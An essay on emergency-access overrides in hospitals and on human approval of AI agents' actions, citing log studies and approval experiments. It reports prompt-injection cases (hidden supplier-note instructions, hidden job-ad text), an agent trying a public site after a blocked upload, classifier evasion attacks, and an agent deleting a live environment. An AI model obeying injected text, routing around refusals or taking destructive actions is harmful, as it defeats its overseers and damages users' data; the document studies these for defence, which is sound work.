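Hospitals need break-glass overrides for patients' records as well as for barcode scanners. A doctor may urgently need to know an unconscious patient's allergies when the software has no record that the doctor is treating that patient. *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal* (Hystad, 2014), a Norwegian master's thesis on access to patient records, notes that most safety-critical systems refuse access in doubtful cases, whereas hospitals have to allow it. Røstad's doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), explains that in a crisis, having the information matters more than privacy.

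Companies that run online services need overrides for outages, and some keep a few all-powerful accounts permanently ready. *The Data Enclave Advantage* (2025) argues that these accounts can cause the incidents they are meant to fix, because an attacker who takes one over gets all its powers at once. It cites a breach at Microsoft as an example.

### Designing an override

The designer has to decide who may invoke the override. *The Data Enclave Advantage* recommends an emergency account that has no permissions of its own and can only request temporary ones, which several authorised people must approve. Hospitals can rarely wait that long, so they usually let a clinician act alone and rely more on the later steps.

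The person then gives a reason, which Norwegian record systems commonly require along with the user's password. But a reason is only the user's claim. *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (2026) proposes that the software instead assess verified evidence of the emergency and open only the smallest set of records relevant to it. Many Norwegian systems limit access more crudely, by making clinicians repeat the override for each part of the record.

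Emergency access should also expire automatically, and the system should alert the security team immediately, so they can cut off access while it is still open instead of finding the entry in a log a month later.

Finally, somebody has to review the override afterwards. Norway's code of conduct for health information tells hospitals to follow up every use of emergency access as a deviation from normal practice. The reviewer should not be the person who used the override. In the sample code of *A Patient-Centric Blockchain Framework for Secure Electronic Health Record Management* (2025), an emergency grant names two physicians, and either can confirm it up to a day after it expires. The physician who opened the record can therefore also confirm that this was justified, so a hospital using this design would still need an outside reviewer.

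### What hospital logs show

*A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Røstad and Edsberg, 2006) examined the access logs of a hospital record system that relied heavily on exceptions. It concluded that staff used the exceptions too often and too widely for them to be considered exceptional.

Hystad reports figures from Røstad's thesis, which appear to come from the same research. At eight hospitals in central Norway, staff used a general exception for 17% of all record openings in one month. It was meant for unforeseen but legitimate access that the normal rules did not cover. Staff used a separate override for true emergencies only 67 times.

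The main cause was that the rules did not match the work. Røstad recommended adding six standard reasons to the system's list, and they describe routine hospital work. They include referrals, outpatient appointments, questions from relatives, and patients who were on the ward but not registered there in the administrative system.

Other hospitals have found similar shares:

| Hospital | What staff had to do | How often |
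|---|---|---|
| Eight hospitals, central Norway | Use the general exception | 17% of record openings |
| Rikshospitalet, Oslo | Use the general exception | About 15% of documents opened |
| Hospital Italiano, Buenos Aires | Justify access in a pop-up | 15% of accesses |
| São João, Porto | Override a warning to see a genetic report | 84% of reports opened |

The Buenos Aires figure comes from *Validating the Access to an Electronic Health Record*, in which Alassia, Benítez and colleagues analysed 20.5 million accesses between July 2013 and June 2014. The pop-up was a milder step than an emergency override, but staff had the same task of explaining why they needed a record.

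Porto's much higher figure comes from a narrow rule. Portuguese law lets only specialists in genetics see genetic reports, so from May 2009 the hospital showed everyone else a warning and asked for a reason. In *Log Analysis of Human Computer Interactions Regarding Break The Glass Accesses*, Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues counted 5,608 attempts by people outside the authorised group up to the end of 2012. In 45% of them, the person gave up at the warning.

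The warning may have prevented fewer openings than this suggests, because people outside the group made 84% of all openings both before and after it was introduced. If it had prevented 45% of their openings and authorised use had stayed the same, their share would have fallen to about 74%. Most of those who gave up had closed the browser, and Ferreira and colleagues suspect that some came back and tried again. However, the list of authorised staff may have gone out of date, which would hide some of the warning's effect.

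### How review breaks down

Suppose a company's reviewers have ten hours a week and need 15 minutes for each override, so they can examine 40. Engineers use the override ten times a week, and one of those uses is improper. The company then tightens its permissions so far that engineers also need the override to restart their own services, and the weekly total rises to 400.

| Overrides a week | Share reviewed | Improper uses reviewed in a year | Cases reviewed for each improper one |
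|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 52 | 10 |
| 40 | 100% | 52 | 40 |
| 400 | 10% | About 5 | 400 |

The engineers are as honest as before, but nine in ten improper uses now escape review. If the reviewers tried to examine all 400, they would have 90 seconds for each. In their sample of 40, they would see an improper case only about once in ten weeks. This is the same kind of monotony that leads approvers to stop reading prompts.

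Real hospitals are in a worse position. At Sørlandet hospital trust in southern Norway, staff used the general exception more than 16,000 times a month in 2013. Reviewing every use at five minutes each would take about 1,300 hours a month, the work of roughly nine full-time employees. According to Hystad, Norwegian hospitals mostly do spot checks, investigate lookups of well-known people, and respond to patients who ask who has seen their record.

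The reasons in the log also become less useful. Røstad and Edsberg judged that the log was too large, and its reasons too standard or uninformative, to audit for misuse. At Rikshospitalet, a third of the heaviest users of the exception did not consciously choose a reason from the list. In Buenos Aires, staff typed about a million reasons of their own in a year, and 52% of these were nonsense or unclear acronyms. They did this much less often as the year went on, and Alassia and colleagues suspect that many had switched to "patient under my care", which took only two clicks. Alassia and colleagues compare this to alert fatigue.

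One of Porto's three heaviest users gave urgency as the reason for 134 of 137 overrides over four years. Another wrote 124 times that they had requested the patient's test. If that was true, they had an obvious need to see the results, and the list of authorised staff should have included them. But a reviewer could not tell from the log whether it was true, because an improper access with the same stated reason would look identical.

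### Three remedies

A hospital can widen normal access so that ordinary work no longer needs an emergency override. Alassia and colleagues planned to do this for staff whose reasons for overriding they could understand, such as nutrition and billing staff. The information needed to grant access is often already in the database. In *Explanation-Based Auditing*, Fabbri and LeFevre (2011) used other hospital data to explain automatically why staff had opened particular records, and could explain over 94% of accesses.

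The objection to wider access is that it is easier to misuse. In two surveys that Hystad cites, between 13.6% and 17.6% of users had read confidential information without a professional reason. Røstad therefore wanted access to depend on each patient's treatment, rather than be widened for whole professions. Sørlandet's system already did this in part, opening a patient's records to staff when the patient had an appointment or a bed on their ward. It still had 16,000 exceptions a month, which suggests that designers will always fail to anticipate some legitimate work, though cruder rules might have led to far more exceptions.

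Supporters of friction would favour making the override harder to use. The 67 emergency uses in central Norway don't show that effort kept the emergency override rare, because staff there had an easier exception for everything else. Separating the two was still useful, because reviewers could examine 67 cases individually, and those cases would have been lost among the thousands of general exceptions.

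Making an override harder to use can also deter people who should use it. Even logging has this effect. In one of the surveys, 5.1% of respondents had at least once avoided reading information they should have read because the system would record it. In the other, 14.7% agreed at least slightly that the thought of the log had stopped them. Some of Sørlandet's staff said having to grant themselves access made them feel distrusted and as if they were doing something illegal. Extra steps would probably deter conscientious people more than those who are merely curious.

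Reviewing a random sample takes the least work but misses most misuse, as the company's reviewers found. Software can choose better cases to review. In a pilot at Oslo University Hospital, a program scored 7.3 million lookups against eight suspicious patterns. It gave 150 an especially high score, and managers followed up 29. That is a manageable number, but it seems low compared with the survey answers, so the program may have missed much of the misuse. Explaining accesses automatically has a different weakness, because finding a good reason to open a record does not prove that it was the actual reason.

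A random sample is much better at finding missing permissions than at finding culprits. If three-quarters of the company's 400 overrides are restarts, about 30 of the 40 cases in a weekly sample will be restarts, and the reviewers will see the pattern within a week. The company can then let engineers restart their own services without an override, and repeat the exercise until few enough overrides remain to review them all. Combining the remedies this way seems more promising than using any one alone, but it works only if the reviewers can change the permissions or get someone else to do so promptly.

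### An agent's request at 3 a.m.

Suppose an agent is monitoring a company's servers overnight when a disk fills up and orders start to fail. It has no permission to delete databases, so it requests emergency access to remove `customers-2`.

The agent should be able to request access but not grant it. The engineer on call for the database should decide, and should reply on a phone the agent cannot operate. If the same engineer gave the agent its task, a colleague should also have to approve any irreversible action.

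An agent's stated reason deserves even less weight than a clinician's. Half the reasons typed in Buenos Aires were obviously useless, but a language model can write a fluent, specific justification for any request, including a mistaken one. The engineer should instead see data directly from the monitoring system and the database.

The grant should cover only what the emergency requires. Here, the agent needs more disk space, so the engineer could let it add storage or move old logs for the next 30 minutes. Permanent deletion is rarely the only way to end an outage. When an urgent action does have lasting effects, a person should approve its exact content, such as the text of a safety warning emailed to every customer.

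If the engineer doesn't answer, the request should pass to the next person on call. Until somebody responds, the agent should take only the reversible steps that the company authorised in advance. If the outage costs £2,000 an hour, a 20-minute wait costs about £670. If a wrong deletion would cost £20,000, the wait is worthwhile as long as the engineer prevents one more often than about once in 30 requests. Losing the live database could easily cost far more than that, which would justify the wait even if errors were much rarer.

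Later review also does less to restrain an agent than a clinician. Clinicians know they could lose their jobs over an improper access, but an agent faces no comparable penalty, and the review can come too late to save the data. Reviews are still useful for finding gaps in permissions. If the agent requests emergency access for the same task several times in a month, the company should decide whether to add that task to the agent's normal permissions or have the agent stop attempting it.

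The hospital logs support the critics' warning that people will turn a frequent exception into a habit, even when they have to explain themselves. They also show a weakness in the third view. Although a log does not depend on an attentive approver, it is of little use unless someone reviews it carefully. Narrow permissions that expire automatically are therefore a safer basis for an override than a promise to check it later.

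## Does the evidence carry over to actions proposed by AI agents?

In most of the studies so far, people checked actions they had chosen themselves, such as a clinician ordering a drug or a customer sending money. A person who approves an AI agent's action is instead checking a request the agent wrote, so a safeguard that works in a hospital or a bank may not work as well for agents.

### How an agent's request differs

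A clinician who types a patient's initials already has a patient in mind, but a developer who asked an agent only to delete old test data may not know whether `customers-2` should be deleted, and so may have nothing to check the agent's request against.

The request may also leave out whatever makes the action harmful. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to put the raw invoice rows in a file called `report.csv` instead, and it asks permission to email that file to the auditor. The user has approved that recipient, and the file name looks ordinary. Somebody who had built the file would know what was in it, but the approver would have to trace its contents back through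 several earlier steps.

Even an approver who sees the exact command may not be able to tell whether it is safe. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) points out that the same command can be safe in one project and harmful in another, because it may run a script that deletes data or reads a password, and the command itself doesn't show this. Antipov's database comparison was an example of this.

Agents can also make requests faster than people can read them. Suppose a company's agents make 500 consequential requests a day, and each takes two minutes to check properly. Checking them all would take nearly 17 hours, enough to keep two people busy all day. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that oversight often demands more than users can keep up with, especially as they are trying to get their own work done through the same agent.

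Unlike a hospital's drug-ordering screen, an agent can also argue for the action it proposes, and it can give a fluent reason for a mistaken deletion. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested a trustworthy display of what an action would do, shown beside the agent's explanation. The display did not protect a simulated approver that relied on the explanation unless the designers removed the explanation. The approvers were programs, so the test cannot show how often people make the same error.

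Finally, an agent may respond to a refusal by trying another way to get the same result. In one case at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. A developer who refuses a deletion command may soon get a request to run a script that does the same thing. Salerno and colleagues therefore recommend letting users rule out a whole approach as well as a single action.

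### A dangerous command among ordinary prompts

In August 2026, Anthropic published the most direct evidence on whether approvers catch dangerous requests, a test comparing people with the AI classifier in Claude Code's auto mode.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

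Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the two figures come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start. Still, the drop of about 70% is close to the two-thirds drop for ordinary pop-ups in the 2014 experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues.

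The testers would also have added little to the classifier. They refused only six of the 116 commands it missed. If their refusals had been unrelated to its decisions, they would have refused about 16.

These figures change the result for the company that handles 10,000 prompts a year, five of them for harmful actions that would each cost £20,000. If its approvers caught 13.6% of those actions, the prompts would save £13,600 and cost £1,667 in approvers' time. If the company already used the classifier, the prompts would catch only about a further 0.6% of them and save £570, which is less than the prompts cost.

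The comparison probably makes the classifier look better than it is. Clearly dangerous commands should be the easiest for such software to recognise, whereas a request to delete `customers-2` looks routine to any person or program that takes it for test data. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked in the test, and software that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

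The testers had less to lose than real approvers because they worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own projects, and had no customers to protect. A developer might look harder at a request that involves their company's data, but might also trust an agent that has worked well for months. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because auto mode lets its agents work for longer without interruption. The company still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

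Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database. Among those in auto mode, 2.4% did. But users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

The test used ordinary prompts, which people can approve with almost no effort. It supports the critics' account of what happens to those prompts. But it did not include a delay, a typed name or a second approver, so it cannot show whether any of these would have raised the 13.6% figure.

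Showing people an agent's plan before it acts might help. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans but approve 97% of its permission prompts. The 97% approval rate doesn't by itself prove carelessness, since a perfect approver would approve 99.95% of requests if one in 2,000 were harmful. But the gap shows that people are willing to disagree with an agent while they are still deciding what they want. If a plan included "delete `customers-2`", the developer would see it at that stage, before the deletion came up as another permission prompt.

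### Interrupting people who supervise agents

*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested warnings on people using agents that an attacker had compromised. Each of the 303 participants completed three of nine realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, writing a cover letter or replying to email. In every task, the attack led the agent to mislead the user or act against their interests.

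The researchers assigned each participant one of three warnings: a disclaimer at the start of the experiment, a small reminder beside each of the agent's replies, or an alert that appeared when the agent produced something suspicious and that stopped the work until the participant acknowledged it. Afterwards, the researchers asked whether participants had noticed anything unusual and counted both "yes" and "unsure".

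By that generous measure, people noticed something 8.6% of the time with the disclaimer, 20% with the reminder and 25% with the alert. They correctly described the attack 2.7% of the time with the disclaimer and 17.2% with the alert.

This is some of the best evidence for interrupting people who work with agents, but it is hard to know how much weight to give it. The paper gives group sizes of 101, 103 and 99 in one place and 183, 60 and 60 in another. The difference between the reminder and the alert is small enough to be due to chance. The alert also appeared only when something was wrong, so it signalled when to look as well as making people stop. If software can recognise suspicious actions that reliably, it could often block them instead.

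The alert helped more when people could easily check the agent's work. In the cover-letter task, hidden text in a job advertisement made the agent write "Universität" for "University", and the alert raised the share of people who noticed something from 6.3% to 40%. In a travel task, the agent added $10 to a rival company's fare. Participants had to verify a price to discover this, and the alert raised the share only from 7.9% to 15%. Most requests to delete a database are more like the travel task, because the approver has to look outside the request to find an error.

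People who missed the attack often trusted agents more after seeing reminders or alerts. One participant said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". An approver might likewise take a forced delay or a typed confirmation as evidence that the company has the risk under control.

Li and colleagues measured whether people noticed a deception, not whether they refused an action. Each session lasted about 40 minutes, so the study cannot show whether the alert would still work after a month of false alarms.

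Supervision can help in other settings. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* that people who watched an agent use websites helped it avoid manipulative designs, such as pre-ticked boxes, but watching narrowed their attention and added to their mental load.

But how much checking people do is a poor sign of how well they supervise. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people overseeing agents ran tests and inspected the results, yet never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about as confident when they missed defects as when they found them. Friction that makes an approver do more may therefore achieve little unless it leads them to the relevant fact.

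### What the prompt shows

Hossain and colleagues tried to put that fact in front of the approver. They gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them harmful, and varied how much the prompt showed. The last column below applies the median time per decision to a day with 500 requests:

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time | Time for 500 requests |
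|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds | 2.3 hours |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds | 3.3 hours |
| Those details, the user's original restriction and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds | 5.4 hours |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence spelled out | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds | 4.6 hours |

In the invoice example, the last version showed the approver that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and was about to send it to the auditor. The approver still had to compare this with the instruction to send totals only.

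Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the consequence seemed to help further, but the difference between the last two rows could be chance. It made no difference for harmful requests that depended on a chain of earlier steps, where people approved seven of 30 with either version. The extra time may have come from reading, but the experiment did not force anyone to wait, so it supports more informative prompts more than it supports enforced delays.

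The prompt can mislead if its information is wrong. Hossain and colleagues took the information in their prompts from a record of what the agent had done, not from the agent's description. The software that would have to find such consequences by itself detected 89% of the violations when they tested it. An approver would see no warning about the other 11%, and a falsely reassuring prompt could be worse than a vague one.

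*Shall We Approve?* found a similar benefit when an AI model was the approver. Models that judged a command by its text blocked harmless commands along with dangerous ones that had identical wording. Predicting a command's effects reduced the harm but not the false alarms, while observing its actual effects reduced both. For the developer, observing the effects would mean first running the deletion on a disposable copy of the system and checking what broke.

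People did much better in this study than in Anthropic's test. Even with the least informative prompt, they refused 45% of harmful requests, compared with 13.6% in Anthropic's test. One likely reason is that half of the requests in this study were harmful, so participants soon learned to expect them.

Harmful actions were also frequent in Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* Participants without a software background supervised 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Those who were asked to approve each action separately blocked roughly 60% of those seven.

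Both results fit the argument for reserving prompts for risky actions, so that approvers find something wrong often enough to keep looking. But seeing fewer prompts was not enough to make Yan's participants more careful. Those who had written standing rules saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, but blocked only about 40% of the overreaching actions. They approved most of the others when asked. Eleven prompts in one session may still be too many for each to stand out, or people who had written rules may have felt they had already dealt with the risk.

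### Whether a person has to confirm at all

Wang and colleagues argue that people still need to confirm actions because only the user knows what the user wants. If they are right, a company has reason to keep a human approver even when a classifier catches much more than people do.

Wang and colleagues start by arguing that instructions leave out a lot. "Fix this bug" does not specify which files the agent may change, and an instruction to read a file and follow it gives authority to whoever wrote the file. A better model could guess more accurately, but only the user knows some of the missing information. For example, a developer may be keeping an old database for a lawsuit that nobody has mentioned to the agent. They cite a system that predicted users' permission decisions with 85.1% accuracy, which means it got about one in seven wrong.

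They also object to using one language model to guard another, because text that fools the agent may fool the guard. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* similarly advises using fixed rules, rather than a language model exposed to the same text, to decide which actions need approval. Some evidence supports this worry. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, built attacks to get past Anthropic's classifier, which missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

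Wang and colleagues' appeal to industry practice is now less convincing. In April 2026, none of the 21 products they examined used automated checks of the user's intent. Four months later, Anthropic announced auto mode as a default, although Claude Code returns to manual approval if auto mode's classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session.

The argument about intent is sound, but it does not show that people should express their intent by approving actions one by one. Wang and colleagues cite research in which agents that could ask users to clarify a task did up to 74% better than agents that could not. That favours asking early, when the answer can still shape the work. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), 81% of 48 participants preferred confirmations at selected points during a task to a single one at the end. Confirmations during the task also reduced the total time, mostly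 when the agent had made a mistake early on. The study did not measure whether they prevented harm.

Approvers can also know what they want but be mistaken about the facts. The developer is the best authority on whether the company should keep its live data, but may be wrong about whether `customers-2` contains it. With the prompt "Delete `customers-2`?", the decision depends on the fact the developer is most likely to get wrong. It would be better to ask the developer what to preserve and have software check whether `customers-2` contains it.

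### Amazon's peer review

Amazon's response to its December 2025 outage is the best-known case of a company adding a second approver after an incident linked to an agent. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the Financial Times' account, which relied on four people familiar with the matter. In that account, engineers let the coding agent Kiro make certain changes, and it decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working in. The interruption lasted 13 hours.

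Amazon blames the outage on a misconfigured role, not AI, and says the same thing could have happened with any tool or a manual change. It says the outage prompted no customer inquiries. It still introduced "mandatory peer review for production access" to learn from the incident. Amazon denies a report that a second event affected AWS.

The two accounts differ on the cause, but in both the weakness was that one person's permissions were enough to take down a live service. A required reviewer could have stopped the deletion whichever account is right. However, Amazon has not published figures on what its reviews catch, so its decision shows that an experienced operator considered them prudent but doesn't show whether they work.

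Peer review might fail when the reviewer relies on the same faulty information as the AI tool. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes four serious incidents on Amazon's shopping site in one week in March. CNBC reported on an internal note with plans for "controlled friction" in changes to the most critical parts of the site. Amazon denies having introduced new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools. It says that only one incident involved such a tool, and that an engineer had followed bad advice the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. A colleague who checked that advice against the same wiki would probably have approved it too.

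### Tested on agents or borrowed

Much of the advice on approving agents' actions still rests on evidence from other fields:

| Safeguard | Tested on agents' work? | Main evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary permission prompt | Yes, by Anthropic, Hossain and colleagues, and Yan | Windows prompts and pop-ups |
| Prompt with fuller information | Yes, in one small experiment | Drug orders |
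| Alert that interrupts the user | Yes, for noticing deception but not for refusing actions | Pop-ups and payment warnings |
| Questions about the agent's plan | Yes, on writing tasks, with no clear benefit | Medical checklists and AI advice |
| Typed confirmation | No known test | Hospital orders and pop-ups |
| Forced delay | No known test | Work choices, purchases and payments |
| Step-up authentication | With simulated approvers only | Card payments |
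| Second approver | No known test | Nurses, simulated flights and bank errors |

Recommendations often go beyond what these tests covered. AWS advises stricter approval for deletions and payments, by several reviewers if necessary, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends a short cancellation window. Neither reports test results. *Who Thinks First?* tested a delay on its own, but with people writing essays with a chatbot.

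Some of these effects should carry over to AI agents because they follow from how the safeguard works. Requiring a second key stops an agent from deleting a database alone, just as it stops a bank clerk from opening a vault alone, provided the agent can't obtain both keys or answer the prompt itself. A 48-hour delay on a deletion preserves the data for that time, whether a person or an agent requested it.

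Findings about how friction affects people's judgement are harder to apply to agents. When clinicians had to type a patient's details, wrong-patient orders fell by about 40%, but those clinicians had chosen the patient themselves. The same reduction can't be assumed when an approver is copying a name that an agent supplied. Habituation may also be worse with agents than in hospitals because the prompts come more often.

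Developers seem to want protection that does not depend on constant checking. When Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, more than half of the answers were that agents should have clear limits, visible actions or reversible effects.

The direct evidence supports the critics on ordinary prompts, because most of Anthropic's testers approved them even when the command was plainly dangerous. Supporters can cite modest gains from interruptions and better information, but nobody seems to have shown that delays or typed confirmations improve decisions about agents' actions. For now, the third view has the best case for carrying over to agents, because limits on what an agent can do, and time to undo its actions, don't depend on the approver having read the request.
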